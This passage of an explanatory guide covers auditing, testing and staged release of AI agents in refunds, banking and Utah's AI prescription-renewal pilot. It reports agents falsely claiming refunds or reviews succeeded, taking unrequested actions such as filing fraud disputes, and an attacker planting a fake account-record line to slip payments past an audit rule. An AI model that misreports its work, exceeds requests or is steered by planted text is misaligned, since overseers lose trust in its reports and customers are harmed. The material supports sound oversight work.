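Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval" in a formal language and ran them on recorded tool calls from security benchmarks. On one benchmark, the rules flagged 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of harmless runs. The errors came mostly from the recordings, which had no timestamps and almost no approvals. When a recording had no approvals, the approval rule flagged every payment in it.

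Recordings of simulated customer service were better, because the agents had instructions to get the customer's agreement before changing anything. A search of the customers' messages found explicit permission in 1,039 runs, about 59% of those in which the agent made a change. Some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed, but having them agree by pressing a button in the app avoids that uncertainty.

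Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that flagged only payments to accounts absent from the customer's earlier transactions. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, while detection of attacks fell from 79% to 70%. An attacker could get 94% of the flagged payments past the rule by planting one line that looked like an entry in the account records. They then accepted an account only if it came from the result of a look-up the agent had actually made. The planted line stopped working, and detection stayed the same. The audit trail should therefore link every result to the call that produced it.

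#### Comparing the reply with the result

Agents often report success when they have failed. In simulated airline and retail customer service, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found false claims of success in 45% to 48% of failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs. In one example, the agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card, but the database had no record of it. Depending on the model, agents falsely claimed success in 13% to 79% of failed runs.

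Newer models have a similar problem in other work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Reviewing files is very different from paying refunds, but an auditor still can't treat an agent's closing message as proof of what it did. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, 10.3% of the reports described an agent that misstated what it had done.

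An agent's false report about a tool call can lead to further mistakes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared, and then created calendar entries for the trip. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent errors, sensibly grades the action and the later report separately. By that approach, an agent that fails to issue a refund and then tells the customer it succeeded has made two errors.

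An LLM judge that reads the transcripts may not catch these claims. Advani tested five judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to take confident wording as a sign of success. A simple statistical program that looked for word patterns scored 0.83. Staff who read the 10% of runs that this program ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they read would be false alarms. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better. For a refund, the payment system's record is better evidence than any reading of the transcript.

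*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the harness create a signed receipt for every call, with facts such as prices, dates and counts, and that software compare the agent's statements with the receipts. This would catch "$86 is on its way" when the receipt shows $64, but not "you should be fine" in reply to a customer who asked whether her warranty still applied.

### Why the model's reasoning is weak evidence

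Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor may not be able to rely on this text to explain the action. In Advani's study, the model that made the most false claims was one that reasons at length. Its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written explanations left out what had driven the answer.

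The rest of the trail is limited too, because it establishes the order of events but not their cause, as Ojewale and colleagues point out. If the agent retrieved an outdated policy and then refused a refund, the trail doesn't show whether the policy was the reason. A better test is to rerun the case with the same versions and change only the policy. If the agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs with the outdated policy and in 1 of 20 with the current one (invented figures), the outdated policy is very probably the cause. This test works only while the provider offers that version of the model.

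The written reasoning is still worth keeping where privacy rules allow, since it may mention a document that nobody had thought to check.

### An audit of 40,000 refunds

Suppose the invented shop's agent made 40,000 refund calls in November. The payment software accepted 38,900 and refused 1,100. (All the figures for this shop are invented.)

The auditor first recomputes the hash chain and compares its latest hash with the outside copy. Software then runs the rules on all 40,000 records. No accepted refund exceeds the $100 cap. Nine refunds exceed the price of the returned item because the agent counted the delivery charge twice. Another 140 have no recorded confirmation. For 128 of these, an old version of the app showed customers the confirmation screen but did not log their answers. The other 12 were issued without the customers' agreement.

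Staff next compare the audit trail with the payment ledger. The ledger lists 38,913 refunds under the agent's login, only 13 more than the audit trail. But matching the records one by one reveals 23 payments with no call record and 10 accepted calls with no payment, which partly cancel out in the totals. Staff trace 19 of the unrecorded payments to an old script that used the agent's login and bypassed the harness. The other four are duplicates that the payment software sent after timeouts. The 10 accepted calls with no payment were for refunds to closed cards, and those customers still expect their money.

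These checks cover every call, so they have no sampling error, but they find only the faults that someone wrote a rule for. A reviewer therefore picks 300 of the 40,000 calls at random and compares each conversation with the record, the policy and the agent's reply. Suppose the reviewer finds no errors.

If 1% of all the calls were wrong, a random 300 would be free of errors only about 5% of the time:

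> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

By the "rule of three" (3 ÷ 300), the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A 1% error rate would still affect 400 of the 40,000 customers.

A sample of 300 calls can't support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, because at that rate it would contain no errors 74% of the time. The shop would need to read about 3,000 calls without finding an error, which at six minutes each would take 300 hours instead of 30. For wrong amounts, the shop would do better to improve the automatic rules, which already cover every call.

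The 1% figure also assumes that the reader notices every error. If the reader notices only half, the limit is about 2%. The shop can measure the share of errors the reader notices by adding some known errors to the pile without telling the reader.

The shop can learn little from this result about small groups of customers. If 800 of the calls came from people who write in limited English, the sample would include about six of them. Finding no errors in six calls is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%, so the shop should draw a separate sample for any group it has reason to worry about.

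Wrongful refusals are mostly missing from the 40,000 calls, because an agent that refuses a refund usually doesn't call the refund tool. To find them, the shop has to read a random sample of the conversations without a refund call.

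## Testing the agent before release

Before release there are no interactions with real customers to audit, so the deployer has to write customer requests, run the agent on them and check the results. In most test conversations, a language model plays the customer.

### Building one test

For the invented shop that sells kettles, a single test might consist of:

- A scenario. A customer's $64 kettle leaks. It arrived 33 days ago with a $22 set of mugs, which she wants to keep. She has forgotten the order number and wants money, not store credit.
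- A simulated customer. It receives these facts, with an instruction to reveal each one only when the agent asks.
- A copy of the company's systems. Test versions of the order and payment software contain her order and respond as the real ones would, but move no money.
- A check of the final state. A program compares the records with the correct outcome, which is one $64 refund to the original card and no other change.
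- A check of the process. Code and an LLM judge examine how the agent got there, for example whether the customer confirmed the amount before the refund.

The words "no other change" matter because Shi and colleagues found that many models do what the customer asked and then take further actions, such as filing a fraud dispute when she asked only for a replacement card.

Most scenarios should come from past requests, roughly in proportion to how often customers make them. The shop then adds rare but dangerous requests, and pairs of requests on either side of each limit, such as day 60 and day 61. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, suggests sorting risks into six categories and linking each to specific tests, which helps expose gaps. A clinic could use the FDA's ten benchmarking elements in the same way. The plan should also include knowledge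 tests and prompt-injection attacks.

The answer key also needs checking. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, is the model for many later tests. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictory policies. To catch such faults, two staff members can work through each scenario by hand before using it to test the agent.

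Some test scenarios should stay hidden from whoever builds the agent, including any AI that helps. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete customer service agents from a company's records, then tested the results on simulated customers the builders had never seen. The coding agents searched the records superficially, asked the client almost nothing and delivered the first design that ran.

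### The right result by the wrong process

Suppose a customer calls her bank to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank requires written confirmation of such reports. Under Regulation E, the bank must tell her this during the call and give her the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but doesn't tell her leaves the same record as one that does.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow legal requirements and company procedures. Its 120 tasks are split equally among banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The requirements and procedures are written as 53 "rule cards", each of which states when a requirement applies and what evidence in the conversation would show that the agent met it. Code checks the order of steps, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted details match those the customer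 confirmed. An LLM judge checks wording, such as missing notices and promises the company can't keep.

The agents reached the correct result in 69% of 840 runs across seven models, but only 14% of the 840 runs also passed the process checks.

| Model | Correct result | Correct result and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
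| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

Each model attempted each task only once, so the differences near the top could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns is far too large for chance to explain.

The gap was widest in banking, where agents reached the correct result in 94% of runs but passed both checks in only 6%. The figures for government benefits were similar, at 84% and 4%. Agents did best in telecoms and utilities, passing both checks in 26% of runs in each. In healthcare, they mostly failed at the task itself, reaching the correct result in only 14% of runs.

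Of the 466 runs with a correct result and a faulty process, the judge alone rejected 329, code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Most of the faults therefore lay in what the agent told the customer or left out. The most notable fault that code caught was in 47 insurance runs, where the agent did not read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim had authority to do so. Insurers usually follow that order, but the law does not require it, so these runs were not necessarily unlawful.

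The grading is strict, because failing even one minor item fails the whole run. The models are also well behind the best available in December 2026. Newer ones may well score higher, but a bank would be unwise to assume so without testing its own agent.

In the main experiment, the agent could only draft an action, and separate software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit actions itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 21% to under 1%, mainly because the rules penalised direct submission. With only that penalty removed, 9 of 120 runs passed. With the checks on customer confirmation removed too, 22 passed, close to the 25 in the main experiment. The agent apparently did about as well as before on everything except getting proper confirmation, which is a good reason to leave that step to ordinary software.

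### Steps the customer doesn't mention

A customer who asks a bank to open an account for her brother won't add "and verify his identity first", so the agent has to know that the rules require this check.

*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 240 tasks in which the request leaves out required safety steps. The researchers took rules from European payments law, American health privacy law and a European security standard for smart home devices, and converted them into two logical forms, "never do B before A" and "whenever A happens, B must follow". They used software to generate sequences of tool calls that obeyed the rules, then removed the safety steps and turned the remaining steps into a request. For example, "create a user, verify her, grant access" became "create a user and grant her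 access".

Thirteen models received the request, the tool descriptions and the regulation itself, and had to write a short program that made the right tool calls. A model passed only if it completed the task and obeyed every hidden rule. Song and colleagues use the term "unsafe success" for cases where a model completes the task but breaks a rule.

GPT-5 passed 75% of the smart home tasks when the request listed the ordinary steps in order, but 28% when it stated only the goal. Customers usually state a goal, so an agent could look much safer than it is if engineers write the test requests as step-by-step procedures. GPT-5 did almost perfectly in the financial tasks, which had only four safety tools, compared with ten in the smart home tasks.

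These models date from 2025 or earlier, and writing a program in one go is different from serving a customer over several messages. The safety rules also cover only the program's calls and their order, so they can't include a requirement such as a maximum transfer amount.

### What code can check

Code should do as much of the grading as possible, because it gives the same result every time. It can check amounts, dates, the order of steps, whether a required notice was sent, and whether a record changed. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), 96 of the 97 tasks in the τ-bench family's banking test rely entirely on such checks. Deciding whether an explanation was clear, a promise was misleading, or a reply was appropriate for a distressed customer takes judgment.

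Many rules combine requirements that code can check with requirements that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the firm met the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If a developer uses code to test the whole rule, the test may pass every disclosure that contains the word "conflict".

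Asking a model to sort the requirements by whether code can check them is risky. Rhodes gave four models 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA guidance. GPT-4o classed 41 of them as checkable by code, while Llama 3.1 classed 145 that way. On the working rules of a credit agent, all four tended to overestimate what code could check, perhaps because those rules include field names such as "customer_consent_logged". That field can show that consent was recorded, but not that the customer understood what she was agreeing to. Rhodes mostly used another model's labels as the reference, so the error rates are rough, but the disagreement between the four models doesn't depend on those labels.

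A person who knows the rules should therefore do the sorting once, before testing starts. A developer can then test each code check by changing the relevant field and seeing whether the verdict changes. Each check should read only fields the agent can't write to.

### Validating an LLM judge

To find out how far to trust a judge, the deployer compares its verdicts with those of experts. Yu and colleagues did this for 120 runs by one of their agents:

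| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed it | 10 | 83 |

The judge agreed with the expert on 88% of the 120 runs. But it passed 10 of the 93 runs that the expert found faulty, and those 10 made up 30% of all the runs it passed. The expert failed more runs than the judge did, so the low scores in CXBench are probably not due to an overly harsh judge. However, the expert was a single software engineer, and the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new runs.

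A shop could better check its LLM judge by having two people who know its policies separately grade the same 200 conversations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the two often disagree, the criteria are too vague, and the shop needs to rewrite them before attributing errors to the judge. The shop then uses half of the conversations to improve the judge's instructions and the other half, only once, to measure its accuracy.

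The conversations used to test a judge must include enough failures to estimate how often it misses them. A judge that catches all 10 failures in a small set could still miss a quarter of failures in general. A good agent produces few failures, so testers may have to plant some.

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If 2% of conversations are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Suppose the judge from the table graded 1,000 conversations, 20 of them faulty. At the same error rates, it would catch about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 145 good ones. Staff would read about 163 conversations instead of 1,000 and miss about two faulty ones. The judge is therefore useful for choosing what staff should read, but not for deciding on its own whether to release the agent.

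The choice of judge can also change the results. When Yu and colleagues regraded 720 runs with GPT-6 Astra, the process verdict stayed the same 92% of the time, but GLM-5.1's score rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. A deployer comparing two versions of its agent should grade both with the same version of the judge.

### The same task, several times

A language model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. For a shop, it is the chance that k customers with the same problem all get the right outcome.

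If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

> 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

To estimate pass^k from test results, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c, the set-up that *CAST* (2026) describes. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes, and average that share over all tasks:

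> pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at the kettle refund, and k is 4. Of the 210 ways to choose four attempts from ten, 70 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. If the agent succeeds in all 10 attempts at a second task, its pass^4 there is 100%, and the average for the two tasks is 67%.

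Comparing an agent's average success rate with its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task eight times in a row, can show what kind of problem it has. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 10. Both score 90% on single attempts, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second has 90%. The second agent is much easier to make safe, because a shop can send those 10 kinds of request to staff.

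Shi and colleagues report that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks at the first attempt on the older airline, retail and telecoms tests in the τ-bench family. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a score of 79.5% on the airline tasks, excluding the faulty ones. Only 26 tasks remain, so each is worth almost four percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

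Even the leading agents fail about half of the tasks on the banking test, and their consistency is lower still. When the test came out, the best agent passed only 9.3% of tasks in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later passed 20.6% in all four, and 37.4% at the first attempt. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, it would have passed only about 2% of them four times (0.374⁴). The model must therefore handle some tasks quite reliably and fail others almost every time. A bank that found the same pattern in its own tests could release the agent for only the tasks it handles reliably.

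### How many tests are enough

If an agent passes every test, its failure rate is probably below some limit that depends on the number of tests, but it may not be zero.

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent conversations are all free of failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

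> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

> p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If some of the tests fail, the shop needs more of them:

| Rate to show, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 tests | 475 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

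The shop should choose one of these columns before testing. Suppose it plans for 3,000 conversations, sees one failure, and then adds 1,750 more to try to qualify under the next column. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-step test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance.

The conversations also have to cover different situations. Running 150 scenarios 20 times each produces 3,000 conversations but tests the agent in only 150 situations. If the agent always fails at a kind of request that makes up 1% of real traffic, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 scenarios includes it (0.99¹⁵⁰). Estimating the failure rate for customers in general therefore requires many different scenarios, although repeating them is still necessary to measure consistency.

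No realistic number of tests is enough for the rarest and worst errors, such as fatal medical advice. The deployer has to prevent these errors with limits enforced by ordinary software or by leaving out the function that could cause them.

### Simulated customers are not people

All these calculations estimate how the agent performs with the customers in the test. If those customers are simulated, 3,000 conversations without a failure are weak evidence of how the agent will perform with people who write differently.

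*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated customers on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, and reached 77.8% with some.

Customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than real people. GPT-4o sent short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The simulated customers complained less when the agent made a mistake. They also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might write only that she needs help with a return.

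Telling a model to behave more like a person may not solve this. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a description based on their findings, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. This was a small trial of one prompt, so another prompt might work better.

A simulated customer can also spoil a test by making things up. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore grades the simulated customer separately from the agent, checking for leaked information, invented facts and conversations that end too early. A shop can check a sample of its own test conversations in the same way and discard the spoiled ones, as long as whoever chooses which to discard doesn't know whether the agent passed.

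Customers' opinions of a conversation can also differ from what the records show. In the same study by Zhou and colleagues, the people playing customers judged 71% of the officially failed conversations successful, and a third of the officially successful ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faults in τ-bench probably explain some of these differences. But a customer may also be pleased with a refund she wasn't entitled to, or annoyed by a correct refusal, so satisfaction can't replace a check of the records.

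Simulated customers are still useful because a shop can't practically hire people for 3,000 conversations every time it changes its agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tests with simulated customers and a smaller set, including both easy and hard tasks, with people. If the agent does markedly worse with people, the shop should trust those results over the simulated ones.

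### Lay users and medical chatbots

The difference can be even larger in medicine. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Adlam explains in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* that some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

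Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that when models were given medical scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone chose the right action only about 56% of the time, so the gap between them and the people using them was mostly in identifying the condition.

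The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted these problems.

All three models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a better model can't fully solve the problem if a patient doesn't mention a symptom or misunderstands the advice. The gap Zhou and colleagues found with the much newer GPT-5.2 also suggests that the problem persists, although they tested it in customer service, which is an easier setting than medicine.

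A clinic can test its own agent by giving lay people a scenario, having half of them use the agent and the other half their usual sources, and recording what each person decides to do. The decision matters more than the transcript because a patient may not understand or follow correct advice.

### Language, literacy and vulnerability

An agent's average success rate can hide a group of customers whom it serves badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete τ-bench retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences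 between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. To test for differences between dialects, a shop therefore has to recruit people who speak them rather than tell a model to write in them. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

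To compare groups fairly, the shop gives them the same scenarios. It needs about 430 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 90%. With 50 in each, it would probably detect only a much larger difference.

Testing whether an agent works for customers with limited literacy means checking what they understood. After the conversation, a tester can ask the customer when the money will arrive and what to do if it doesn't. If the customer can't answer, the agent's reply was too hard to follow, even if everything in it was true. The written scenarios should include short messages, misspellings and customers who answer only one of the agent's two questions.

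Vulnerable customers often don't describe themselves as vulnerable. In a bank's test, a customer might mention in her fourth message that her husband "used to deal with all this". A good agent would notice that she may have recently been bereaved or separated, and offer to let her speak to a person. Trained actors can play these roles without causing anyone real distress. Staff who work with vulnerable customers, or a charity that supports them, can help write the scenarios.

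### A release decision

The invented shop now has to show that its refund agent keeps to its intended use. Before testing, the head of customer service and the shop's risk manager write down the thresholds and agree that the agent must meet all of them. (All the figures are invented.)

| Requirement | Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds are impossible | 500 requests sent straight to the payment software, for amounts over $100, other customers' orders or different cards | It refuses all 500 | 500 refused |
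| Wrong amounts below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 different simulated refunds, checked by code | No wrong amounts | **1 wrong** |
| Few wrongful refusals | 600 valid claims | At most 10 refused, which puts the rate below 3% | 6 refused |
| Injuries go to a person | 300 conversations that mention an injury, read by staff | No misses | 0 missed |
| Consistent results | 100 common refunds, eight attempts each | All eight correct for at least 95 of the refunds | 97 |
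| Works for real people | 100 fluent English speakers and 100 people with limited English | At least 90 succeed in each group | 96 and **84** |

The agent misses two thresholds, so the shop doesn't release it. The head of customer service points out that 90% of the 200 people succeeded and that one wrong refund in 3,000 is a better rate than the shop asked for. But the success threshold applied to each group separately, and with one error in 3,000 the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 630. If the shop had set its thresholds after seeing the results, it might well have persuaded itself to release the agent.

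The wrong refund went to a customer who had bought two lamps in a half-price offer. The agent refunded the full price of one. The developers change the order software so that it calculates each refund and the model can no longer supply an amount. Of the 16 people with limited English who failed, 11 gave up at a confirmation screen that read "Authorise reversal to original payment method", so the developers change the text to "Send $64 back to your card ending 0417?"

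The shop then repeats every test, because either change could have broken something else. It recruits new people and writes 3,000 new refund scenarios, since passing the old ones might show only that the developers had fixed the case they knew about. This time there are no wrong amounts, 95 fluent speakers and 94 people with limited English succeed, and the other results stay within their thresholds.

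The shop approves the agent for a small share of its customers. It keeps the group small partly because a test with 100 people is limited. An agent that served only 85% of customers with limited English would still reach the threshold of 90 about one time in ten.

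## Releasing the agent in stages under human review

The invented shop has approved its refund agent for a small share of its customers, but it doesn't have to let the agent pay refunds unaided from the first day. In a staged release, the deployer expands the agent's use or autonomy in steps, and the agent must meet set targets before each step. There are usually four stages.

| Stage | How a $64 refund works | What must be true before the next stage | What sends the agent back |
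|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff handle the request; the agent drafts its own decision, which has no effect | The agent is right about as often as staff are, with no serious errors | A serious error, which returns it to testing |
| Approval of every action | The agent proposes the refund and a person approves or corrects it | Corrections are rare and minor, and approvers catch most planted errors | A new kind of serious error, even if the approver caught it |
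| Review afterwards | The agent pays, and a person checks every refund within a day | Error rates stay below the limit for every customer group | Serious harm, or an error rate above the limit |
| Sampling | The agent pays, and staff check a random sample and every complaint | There is no further stage | The same, or a change that the earlier results don't cover |

Silent running, like the FDA's shadow deployment, tests the agent's decisions but not its conversation. If the clerk asked whether the kettle hurt anyone, the agent can look faultless even if it would never have asked.

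Reviewing actions afterwards works only for mistakes that someone can undo in time. If the shop finds on Tuesday that the agent refused a valid refund on Monday, it can pay the customer and apologise. But if a clinic finds a day late that the agent should not have renewed a patient's blood thinner, she may already have taken two tablets by the time it phones her. Some actions should therefore stay at the approval stage permanently.

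Each stage needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of cases. The shop could pay 3,000 refunds in the first week of January without yet hearing from the customers whose money went to closed cards.

Returning the agent to a stage where people approve each refund requires staff. At one minute each, approving 40,000 refunds a month would take 667 hours. If the shop has given the reviewers other work, its only option when something goes wrong is to switch the refunds off.

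### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented staged release is in Utah, where the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The service went live in January 2026. Doctronic's AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

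Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, covers 192 drugs. Most are common long-term treatments, such as statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood pressure tablets. The list excludes controlled substances but includes several blood thinners.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. The AI then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds a renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

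A case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, if the case is too complex, or if the drug may be causing a problem. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal to one. But if the software can't identify her or read her label, she gets only an email address for technical support, which is little help if she is about to run out of tablets.

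The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

Each phase has measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but no pass marks. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, and it isn't obvious whether a higher share would be good or bad. The plan also doesn't specify any result that would send the AI back a phase, though the office can end the pilot at any time.

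The office has since tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the next step separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The office also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

#### Insurance and liability

The signed agreement has no insurance clause. It preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated 6 May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office now says that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insure, before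 they enrol a patient.

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. However, under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was to be its named prescriber. In phase three, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case and would not face discipline from the division over it.

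### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28%. Doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

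The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent review.

A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Sending a random sample of the approved renewals to a second doctor as well would reduce this bias.

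It would also show how often doctors disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. That is the right comparison, but second opinions on disputed cases alone aren't enough to make it. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should now publish every quarter how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured disagreement rate for pairs of human reviewers. They should also publish the results that triggered each change of phase.

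The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If it never asked a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, her file could still look complete. In its May memorandum, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before every renewal of three blood thinners, and that a doctor see the patient at about day 90. The office also conceded that a dispensing record lacks the test results and clinical notes in a full health record. But because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video consultation, but still serve those who decline both.

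After about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside red team, whose testers behave like attackers, had found potential vulnerabilities under hostile use. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that fixed blocks prevent the supply of controlled substances.

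Staged release does little about attackers, because 250 honest patients won't reveal what a dishonest one could do. As a separate condition for moving to the next stage, a deployer should repair and retest any weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

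The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

The state was probably right not to suspend the first phase, because a doctor was still approving each prescription and a suspension would have ended the collection of evidence. But that argument doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI would act first. The state could also easily have consulted the board before launch.

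Other critics had focused on evidence. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. Doctronic's proposal included a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

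As a result, the office and the board set up a joint working group, and the state started the independent review. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

### Acne and psychiatric prescriptions

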